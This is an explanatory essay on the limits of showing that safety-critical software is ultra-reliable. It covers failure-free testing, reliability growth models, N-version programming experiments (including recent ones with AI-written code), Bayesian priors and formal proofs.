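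Even at 320 tests a second, one core could run the 4.6 million tests that support a limit of 10^-6 per demand at 99% confidence in about four hours. At the same rate per core, a 32-core computer would take three and a half days to run the three billion needed for 10^-9 per demand at 95%. Ashmore does not go that far, but the number of tests no longer makes this impractical for a small program that responds to separate demands.

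Ashmore is more cautious about real-time software, for which the requirement is stated in hours, and says that testing for millions of hours is "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Whether it is plausible depends on how many computers the tester can afford. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10^14 inputs. At Ashmore's speed, a 32-core computer would need about 330 years to test them, and a thousand such computers would need four months. That estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the flight software is as small as his algorithm and that a simulated aircraft can respond to it as quickly. Still, an aircraft manufacturer could probably buy that much computing if it were the only obstacle.

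In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast, cheap computers have made it feasible to run very extensive tests on emulators, programs that imitate the hardware on which the software will run. They argue that doubts about the test harness (the equipment and software that feed inputs to the program) and the oracle (which judges whether the outputs are correct) then matter more than the number of tests. If either might be wrong, the tester's confidence has a limit that extra tests cannot raise.

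An example shows how quickly testing reaches the limit. Suppose an engineer thinks a program's failure rate is equally likely to be 10^-9 or 10^-5 per hour. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that the oracle cannot recognise the failures that the worse program would produce. A million hours without an observed failure would almost rule out the worse program with a working oracle, which would be expected to show ten failures in that time, but would be no evidence against the worse program with an oracle that cannot recognise its failures. The probability of that second combination rises from 0.5% before the test to about 1% afterwards, because the test has nearly eliminated the first, which had a probability of 49.5%.

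The chance of a failure in the next hour is now roughly 0.01 × 10^-5, or 10^-7, which is a hundred times the target. Another three billion failure-free hours would barely change that. The engineer would do better to spend the money checking the oracle or building a second one by a different method.

In the retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini say they wanted to show how much failure-free operation a given claim needs at a given confidence, so that readers could judge whether they had the funds to test for that long. They deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, though other writers had read them that way, often putting the limit at a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand.

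They add that the feasible limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it, and what engineers know about similar systems. They think it would be absurd to apply one limit both to a nuclear protection system, which might in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, and to the large network of programs that runs air traffic control. The limit can also change with technology. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a reactor then proposed for Britain had a required failure probability of 10^-9 per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

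### Experience from a whole fleet

Aircraft in service provide many hours of testing at no extra cost, with an operational profile that is correct by definition. Some products have shown very high reliability this way. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

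Even a whole fleet of airliners, however, does not fly enough hours to demonstrate a limit of 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini's thousand aircraft fly only about 100 million hours in their 30 years. If none of them has the failure, the formula gives a limit of 3 × 10^-8 per hour at 95% confidence, thirty times higher than 10^-9. Daniels and Tudor quote a Boeing count of 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide. If all of them carried the same software and flew nine hours a day, they would need about 33 years without a failure or a change to the software to reach three billion hours.

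The evidence also arrives too late to inform the decision to approve an aircraft. Before the fleet has flown any of these hours, a regulator has to decide whether to let the first aircraft carry passengers. If a hundred aircraft then fly for a year without a failure, that supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 10^-5 per hour, and the early passengers are part of that test. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that even if engineers did achieve ultra-high reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

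Flying a fleet can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but sometimes people are hurt. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude, injuring several passengers. According to Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), Airbus said a recent incident had shown that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the A320 family's flight controls, and industry sources identified the incident as this flight. An emulator would reveal such a problem only if its designers had thought to include radiation.

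Airbus ordered an immediate software change, which industry sources said would disrupt about half the global fleet. Airlines were to return about two-thirds of the affected jets to an earlier version. For those aircraft, the relevant record is the hours the fleet had flown with the earlier version, and the failure-free hours logged on the newer one no longer count.

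## Why finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the test

The failure-free formula uses only the test hours since the last change to the program. Restarting the count after every fix seems wasteful, because a team that has tested and repaired a program for a year may have seen a hundred failures, and most of its repairs probably helped. Reliability growth models also use the times between those earlier failures.

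### How a reliability growth model works

Testers run the program on inputs drawn from its operational profile until it fails, record how long it ran, fix the fault and start again. If successive runs last 2, 3, 7, 12 and 20 hours, the program seems to be improving. An analyst chooses a type of curve that could describe the improvement, fits it to the times, and uses it to estimate the current failure rate and predict the rate after more fixes.

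The method is appealing because it gives a figure for the latest version of the program, which may have run for only a few minutes. Someone who left the last bug in place would have to test the program as a black box, as in the previous section. Butler and Finelli wanted to know how much testing the model saves by taking the fix into account.

### The extrapolation for program A1

They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had followed six programs through successive rounds of debugging. For a program known as A1, the logarithm of the failure probability fell roughly along a straight line as bugs were removed, so Butler and Finelli fitted the line

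ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n,

where p is the probability of failure per input when the nth bug appears. On this line each fix divides the failure probability by e^1.415, or about four. The right-hand column of the table comes from the formula.

| Bug | Measured failure probability per input | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
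| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

The target was again the flight-control limit of 2.78 × 10^-15 failures per input. The line first drops below that limit at bug 24, so the team must find and remove 23 bugs. After the first 22 are removed, the program fails on about one input in 107 trillion. At ten inputs a second, the average wait for the next failure is 340,000 years. Adding the predicted waits for the first 22 bugs brings the total to about 450,000 years.

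For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The wait is shortest for the program that improved fastest, which would need only 9 fixes, and longest for the one that improved slowest, which would need 58.

These figures assume that the straight line continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. For A1 there is already reason to doubt this, because the last measured value is three times higher than the line and the last three fixes divided the failure probability by only about 1.5 each, on average. If later fixes did no better, the team would need about 65 more and would wait nearly 900,000 years for the last bug to appear.

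Even a perfect model would save little testing time. The tester can't credit the last fix until the last bug causes a failure, and at that point the program is only one fix short of the target, so it fails almost as rarely as a program that meets the target. If that fix divides the failure probability by four, the wait is at best about a quarter of the 1.14 million years that a program exactly at the target would run, on average, before failing.

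Butler and Finelli also considered a slower system, which receives one input a minute and which testers can run a thousand times faster than real time. For a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years, and 42 years for A1. A1's last bug would take about 22 billion tests to find, which a modern 32-core computer could run in under a month if the program were as simple as the one Ashmore tested. But in about seven months, the same computer could run the 180 billion tests that, if none failed, would support the limit directly at 95% confidence. A team that can run the first set of tests can probably run the second, whose result doesn't depend on the trend continuing.

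### Why debugging yields less and less

Littlewood and Strigini give a more ordinary example, from the testing of a military-style command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after every tenth failure from the 40th to the 130th. Littlewood's reprint of the figures gives their unit as seconds, which the table converts.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
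|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 hours | 4.8 minutes | 22 |
| 70 | 4.5 hours | 7.3 minutes | 37 |
| 100 | 11.7 hours | 12.9 minutes | 54 |
| 130 | 20.7 hours | 17.6 minutes | 70 |

The program became more reliable, but the total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Even if the ratio of test time to mean time to failure stopped rising at 70, a mean time to failure of a billion hours would still take 70 billion hours of testing, or about eight million years.

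This is one program and one model, but Littlewood says that every data set his research centre has analysed follows the same pattern. In another of his examples, a system already in use was still failing about once every hundred hours after several hundred failures and the design changes made in response. He could not tell whether its failure rate was approaching zero or some higher limit.

Some faults cause failures far more often than others. Suppose the corner shop's till has a second fault, which misprices one basket in fifty. The shopkeeper will notice it on the first day, and fixing it prevents ten failures a day. The fault in baskets of more than 99 items takes about 200 days to appear, and fixing it prevents one failure every 200 days. As testing goes on, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one prevents fewer failures.

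Even if every fix works, debugging can take as long as a failure-free test. If a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it is still undiscovered after t hours is e^(−λt), so on average it still adds λe^(−λt) to the program's failure rate. Very frequent faults add almost nothing because testers have almost certainly found them, and very rare ones add little because they seldom cause failures. The largest contribution, about 0.37/t, comes from a fault that causes a failure about once in t hours. Ten such faults add 3.7/t. If nothing is known about the rates of the ten faults, guaranteeing an average failure rate of 10^-9 per hour therefore takes 3.7 billion hours of debugging, compared with three billion hours for a failure-free test of the same limit at 95% confidence.

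Adams's IBM figures for nine products show how widely faults in real software vary in the rate at which they cause failures. He sorted the faults into eight classes by how long one machine would take, on average, to encounter them. In every product, between 31% and 35% of the faults fell in the rarest class, at about 5,000 years. Faults that a machine would encounter within about 19 months made up at most 1.1%. The rates are estimates from customers' reports, where even the rarest faults can show up because a thousand machines together would fail from such a fault about once in five years.

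Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, worked out what these differences mean for a typical user. The two rarest classes account for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures. The two most frequent classes account for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. They use these figures to argue for statistical testing, since it tends to find the most troublesome faults first. This is a strong argument for an ordinary business program, where the team can sensibly stop testing once the frequent faults are gone.

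An IBM customer could reasonably ignore a fault in Adams's rarest class, which causes a failure about once every 5,000 years, but aircraft software cannot tolerate one if the failure would be catastrophic. That rate is about 2.3 × 10^-8 per hour, so a single such fault would put a program more than twenty times over the 10^-9 limit.

### What a fix does to the earlier record

The calculations so far assume that every repair succeeds. Suppose the programmer who fixes the till's 99-item fault accidentally changes how the till applies discounts. The old fault affected one basket in 100,000, and the new one might affect one in ten.

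Most growth models treat fixes as perfect or smooth out occasional setbacks. Littlewood notes that a model can easily allow for a repair that does nothing, by adding a parameter for its probability, but that allowing for a repair that introduces a new fault is much harder. The history before the last failure contains no direct information about the last fix. An analyst could estimate what proportion of earlier fixes had gone wrong and apply that to the latest one, but even a small chance of a bad fix can undermine a very strong claim. If a growth model predicts 10^-9 failures per hour, and there is a 2% chance that the last fix introduced a fault with a rate of 10^-5, the overall chance of a failure in the next hour is about 2 × 10^-7.

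Littlewood thinks this is the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, because it applies at every reliability level. A reactor protection system's reliability requirement may be modest enough that diminishing returns don't matter much, but its assessors would still have to worry about the last fix.

How often repairs go wrong is less certain. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced the failures in his IBM data and found that attempts to fix other failures had introduced the causes of most of them. This claim supports the development method they were promoting, which does away with debugging by programmers. Littlewood and Strigini draw a more limited conclusion from Adams, that for some large systems reliability levels off after a long history of fixes because a fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as better.

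After a fix, an assessor still has to decide how much weight to give the earlier test results. Littlewood and Wright (1997) addressed this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after one of them took part in discussions about a nuclear reactor's shutdown software. The operator had agreed that the software should complete 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, enough to support a limit of 10^-3 on the probability of failure per demand at 99% confidence. The discussions turned to what should happen if the software failed during the test and the programmers fixed the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the test.

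Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test from zero after each fix can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the demands before the failure. It ignores the failure itself, which is evidence that the team does poor work or that the problem is hard. Also, if the test can be repeated indefinitely, a bad program will eventually pass by luck.

They instead use Bayesian statistics to combine the old record with the new one. They first treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r failures in n demands, the probability that the true value is p is proportional to p^r(1 − p)^(n−r). The program passes when 99% of this distribution lies below 10^-3. The result depends only on the total number of demands and the number of failures, so a table calculated in advance gives the length of every later test.

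| Failures so far | Total demands to be 99% sure that p is below 10^-3 | Total demands for an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

Under the first rule, if the program fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must pass another 5,635 demands, about a thousand more than the original test. It needs only 2,033 more if the failure comes on the last demand, because the earlier demands without failure still count as evidence.

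In the right-hand column, the requirement is a prediction about future use. A program that has handled 4,602 demands without a failure has, on the same assumptions, about an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000. One failure roughly squares that chance, to about 67%, and the total number of demands has to roughly double to restore it to 82%. Under this rule, a failure always makes the next test longer than the original, and even one on the last demand requires 5,079 more. Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule for safety-critical software, since being 99% sure that p is below 10^-3 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher.

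Neither rule models the repair itself. Both treat the failure probability as unchanged throughout, so they give no credit for removing the fault. Littlewood and Wright defend this on the grounds that the fault may have been one of the tiny ones in Adams's data. They admit that the rules also make no allowance for a fix that makes the program worse. Suppose a fix after a failure on the last demand has left the program with a failure probability of exactly 10^-3. It would then have a 13% chance of getting through the 2,033 demands that the first rule requires, but only about a 0.6% chance of getting through the second rule's 5,079. Shortening a test because of a good record is therefore risky unless there is separate evidence that the fix did no harm. (The same question arises for language models, which companies update often.)

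Recent methods are more careful about what the assessor believes before testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states only the probabilities that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that p is below 10^-3. The method then finds the least favourable beliefs consistent with those statements and uses them to calculate the lowest chance that the program will survive a given number of future demands. That chance rises with each success and falls with each failure. But the method also assumes a constant failure probability, so it does not settle how much the earlier test record counts after a fix.

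### Where growth models are useful

Growth models work much better for a program that fails every day or every week, because testers can check the predictions. After each fix, the model predicts how long the program will run before its next failure, and testers compare that prediction with the actual time. If the model predicts the median time to the next failure, about half of the actual times should be shorter. When nearly all of them are shorter, the model is too optimistic and the analyst can drop it.

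These checks are necessary because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, no model is always accurate and nobody can tell in advance which will suit a particular program. They recommend applying several models to the same failure data and gradually learning which to trust. In at least one industrial project, predictions made from test data proved accurate in later use. Bad fixes are also less worrying at these levels, partly because a serious new fault in a program that runs all day will soon cause a failure.

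The predictions also depend on a steady debugging process. Littlewood warns that the trend may not hold if a new team takes over the debugging or the developers add new functions partway through.

For a failure-rate limit of 10^-9 per hour, however, a program close to the target almost never fails, so there is nothing to compare with the predictions. Butler and Finelli see little reason to believe that a model accurate for moderately reliable programs will also be accurate for ultra-reliable ones. They add that a model that does worse on ordinary programs might even do better on ultra-reliable ones, and that no experiment could show this.

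## Why redundant versions of a program fail together

In design diversity, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. The approach is borrowed from hardware, where it works well. If it worked equally well for software, a few months of testing could support a claim of 10^-9 failures per hour.

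### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that three versions each fail on one input in a million, and that they fail independently, so that one version's failure on an input makes the others no more likely to fail on it. The voted system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If p is each version's failure probability, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three fail with probability p³. The sum is

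P = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

For p = 10^-6, this is about 3 failures per 10^12 inputs. Butler and Finelli assume one input a second, which gives a failure rate of about 10^-8 per hour.

The saving in test time would be large. By the failure-free formula, three million inputs without a failure support p = 10^-6 at 95% confidence, which takes five weeks at one input a second. Testing the voted system directly for the same 10^-8 per hour would take about 32,000 years. If four months of testing showed that each version failed on no more than three inputs in ten million, the calculated rate for the system would fall to 10^-9 per hour.

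Multiplying probabilities like this is reasonable for physical breakdowns. Butler and Finelli describe redundant computers in separate chassis, each with its own power supply, electrically isolated and shielded from the environment, so a component that wears out in one has no obvious way of affecting the others. But every copy of a computer has the same design faults, and three computers running one program will all have the same bugs. Programmers working separately are supposed to make different mistakes, and the calculation depends on that.

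### The Knight and Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. No experiment had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported such an experiment in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that people who work separately on a difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes.

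Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program, a simple anti-missile system, reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student debugged their version with 15 sample inputs and any other tests they devised. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

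Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program that had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the oracle's or if it stopped with an error. Six versions never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average across all 27 was about 700.

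To work out how many joint failures independent versions would produce, they used each version's own failure rate. The probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. If the versions failed independently, a million inputs would produce about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, which they calculated to be about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

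The prediction was even further off than the total suggests. Three or more versions failed on 704 of those inputs, whereas the same calculation predicts less than one such input in the million. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

Versions written at different universities also failed together, so having the same teachers does not explain the shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

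About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the programs had to use. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame any of the shared faults they examined on the specification, which an earlier project had debugged.

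They cautioned that the result applied to one small problem and that other programs might behave differently. The result showed that a reliability figure calculated by assuming the versions fail independently could be far too optimistic, but it did not show that N-version programming was useless.

### The critics and the 1990 reply

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered it point by point in their 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

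Avizienis called the students' work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that he had no data to support this, and that their versions were better than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the versions failed on 27% of inputs on average, although the experimenter may have picked difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures fell short of what life-critical software needs. Avizienis may therefore have been right that a stricter process would remove some shared faults, but it would also remove unshared ones, and the remaining faults could still make versions fail together.

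Critics also complained that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened out versions unfit for the experiment. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. One plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

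Avizienis's group had run its own experiment with six programs in six languages, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The group had published no failure rates, so nobody could check whether its programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

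The participants in all these experiments were students. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might give different results, but they saw no reason to expect fewer joint failures. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still shared failures with the program of a student who had none.

The best answer to the critics was a larger experiment led by NASA, which Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The team included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. Another critic, Michael Lyu, still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in a later paper with Cai and Vouk, *An Experimental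 Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

### Why some inputs defeat several programmers

Program versions written by programmers who never communicate can still fail together if some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee built a mathematical model on this idea in 1985.

Suppose one basket in 1,000 at the shop's till includes a refund on an item bought at a discount, and one programmer in ten gets these refunds wrong. All the programmers handle every other basket correctly. They work alone, so each has a 10% chance of making the mistake, whatever the others do.

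| | Predicted by multiplying | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Two given versions fail together | 10^-8 | 10^-5 |
| A vote among three versions fails | 3 × 10^-8 | 2.8 × 10^-5 |

Suppose each programmer independently has a 0.1 chance of making a mistake that causes a shop till's program to fail on one basket in 1,000. An average version then fails on 10^-4 of baskets, so if versions failed independently, two would fail together on 10^-8 of baskets. But there is a 0.01 chance that both programmers make the mistake, and their programs then fail on the same baskets. The average rate of joint failure is therefore 10^-5, a thousand times the rate predicted by independence. Majority voting among three versions reduces the till's failure rate by a factor of 3.6, whereas independent failures would give a factor of more than 3,000.

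The average also covers two very different kinds of trio. In 97.2% of trios, at most one programmer made the mistake, and the vote is always right on these refunds. In the remaining 2.8%, at least two did, and the vote is always wrong on them, so the three versions are no better than one faulty version. The shopkeeper cannot tell which kind of trio she has bought without testing it on these refunds.

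In general, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input x. The average failure probability of one version is E[θ], the mean of θ over the inputs met in use. For two versions failing together it is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if versions failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, separately written versions fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

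Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B. The variance then becomes a covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the versions fail together less often than if they failed independently. This is a reason to have teams work differently as well as separately. Nuclear engineers try to do this when they back up one reactor protection system with another of a different kind. But developers still have to find methods whose difficult inputs do not overlap, and they need evidence of this.

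Programs written by language models can also fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the interceptor experiment with AI coding agents, systems in which a language model can write, run and correct code. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 versions passed the 200-test screen. At least two versions failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Of the 146 pairs in which the versions were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many versions calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle.

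In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still far more than they would if they failed independently. Changing the models' instructions made almost no difference. Programs shared more failures on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, as one would expect if shared difficulty is the cause.

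### Why testing cannot confirm independence

A manufacturer might accept all this and still hope that its own three versions are an exception. Butler and Finelli, adapting an argument of Douglas Miller's, show why tests cannot establish that for an ultra-reliable system. Without assuming independence, the probability that a voted system fails is

P = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2P(all three fail).

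The system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so for it to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair must also fail together less than once in a billion hours. Checking that directly takes about three billion hours of testing, the same as for a single program.

In their example, three versions each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. If the versions were independent, joint failures would occur at about 3 × 10^-10 per hour for the three pairs combined. Suppose the true rate is 10^-7. A century of testing (about 877,000 hours) would then produce 0.09 joint failures on average, with a 92% chance of none. The tester would be tempted to conclude that the versions are independent and to claim a rate more than 300 times lower than the real one. By the failure-free formula, a century without a joint failure supports only an upper limit of 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour on the joint failure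 rate.

Experiments can show that program versions do not fail independently, but they cannot confirm independence at the reliability that safety-critical systems require. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their versions were unreliable enough to fail together many times in a million inputs. Versions reliable enough for an airliner would probably never fail together in any practical experiment, whether or not their failures were independent.

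Butler and Finelli also consider replacing the independence assumption with a formula that predicts joint failures from things testers can measure, such as each version's failure rate. But researchers would have to derive the formula from much less reliable programs and trust it in the ultra-reliable range, just as users of a growth model have to trust its curve.

### What design diversity does achieve

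Voting did help in the interceptor experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average version failed on 7.0 × 10^-4 of inputs, while an average trio with majority voting failed on 3.7 × 10^-5, a rate 19 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the trios' failure rate would have been more than 600 times lower than a single version's.

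The gain from voting varies widely, from about 2 to 64 across the six simulated conditions in the NASA data, some of which included failed sensors. Les Hatton had argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions are better value than one excellent version, and that this advantage increases as the reliability target rises. To check whether voting helps more as versions improve, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions from the interceptor data one at a time. The gain fell at first and then mostly rose, to as much as 92. In the NASA data, however, it was smallest in the condition where single versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult, if possible at all, to tell in advance which pattern a project will follow.

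In Ron and colleagues' experiment with AI-written programs, single versions averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and trios averaged 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting among five versions raised the share of completely correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain there would have been if the versions had failed independently.

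Diverse versions are also useful for detecting errors. The A310's two flap programs disconnect the system if their outputs differ by too much, and the crew can still land the aircraft using backup procedures. The Gothenburg signals turn red if the outputs of their two programs differ. This works whenever the programs give different answers, even if both are wrong, but it requires a safe state to fall back on. Testers can also use a second version as the oracle, checking the first version's output against it. Neither method detects an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

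Suppose testing has shown that each of three versions fails less than once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the voted system would have a failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour. A nineteenfold gain over a single version would give about 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the aviation limit. Even that gain is an average over many trios of student programs. An alternative is to pair a well-tested version with one simple enough that it may contain no faults. The reliability estimate then depends on a judgement about how likely the simple version is to be perfect, rather than on the assumption that versions fail independently.

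## What proofs and prior evidence can add to testing

An engineer may judge that a simple program probably contains no faults because she has read a proof that it is correct, or because she knows that the same team's earlier programs never failed. Bayesian statistics can combine that judgement with test results. She first states how plausible she finds each possible failure rate, as a probability distribution called the prior. Bayes' theorem then determines how far the test results should change the prior, and the revised distribution is called the posterior.

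### Starting from no prior knowledge

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an engineer who knows nothing about the program, and they represent her ignorance by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. A program with a failure rate of r per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−rt). After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is therefore proportional to e^(−rt), and scaling the curve so that its total is 1 gives te^(−rt). The chance of surviving another u hours is the average of e^(−ru) over this distribution, for r from zero to infinity:

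∫ te^(−rt) e^(−ru) dr = t/(t + u).

If a program has run for time t without failing, its chance of running for a further time u without failing is one half when u equals t. After a year without failure, for example, it has an even chance of running for another year and one chance in eleven of running for another ten. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, and a 95% chance requires 19 billion.

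Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about the program. They therefore work an example with real prior beliefs. The requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. They describe the prior by two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a record of a failures in b earlier hours. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another u hours is

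((b + t)/(b + t + u))^a.

They look for values of a and b that would make 1,000 hours enough. With a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, an engineer already gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the test raises it to 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before the test is 49.9%. With b = 1, it is only 25%, but that is still a strong belief about a program nobody has run. The engineer's final confidence is therefore justified only if she has good reasons for her prior.

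### The track record of a method

One possible reason is that the method used to write the program has worked before. Suppose a company has used it for n programs and all of them met their reliability requirements. Littlewood and Strigini treat the programs as independent trials with the same unknown chance of success, and again start from ignorance. The probability that the next program will succeed is then

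(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Ten successes give 92% confidence that the new program meets its target, and it takes 98 successes to reach 99%. Suppose the company has had ten, and a program that misses its target fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour. The chance of a failure in the next hour is then about 8% of 10^-5, or 8 × 10^-7. Testing the new program for 100,000 hours without a failure, which takes 11 years on one copy, reduces this only to about 3 × 10^-7.

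Even this is optimistic, because if the requirement was 10^-9 failures per hour, nobody knows whether the earlier programs met it. The new program also has to resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity that would show, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

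### Proofs of correctness

A proof can cover every possible input, which neither tests nor a track record can do. The programmer writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the code meets it. For the shop's till, the specification might require the bill to equal the sum of the prices of the items. The proof then has to show that the bill is right for an empty basket, and that if it is right for any given basket, it is still right after the customer adds another item. Together these two facts cover baskets of any size. If the code went wrong at 100 items, the programmer would be unable to prove the second fact and would discover the fault while trying.

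Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proved program can still fail because the proof may contain an error, made by a person or by the software that produced it. An assessor could assign a probability to such an error, but it would be hard to estimate. If the proof were wrong, she would know nothing about the program's failure rate, which might be very high or very low. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly.

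The other problem, which Littlewood and Strigini considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world. The till's proof may assume that the scanner reports each item once. If the scanner sometimes reports an item twice, the till overcharges customers even though the proof is valid. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they did not think there were any such problems yet.

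Tests of a partly proved compiler suggest both the value of proof and its limits. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and looked for cases where the compiled versions behaved differently. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Yang and colleagues found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But after about six years of processor time, they had not found the proved stages producing wrong code, though they had found such errors in other compilers' equivalent stages.

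The six years of testing do not give a failure rate for CompCert, because the random programs did not follow an operational profile. The contrast with the other compilers is still good evidence that proof prevents faults that ordinary development leaves in. One bug the testing did find came from a mismatch between the processor and its formal description. The description left out a limit on the size of numbers in an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions with numbers too large for the processor.

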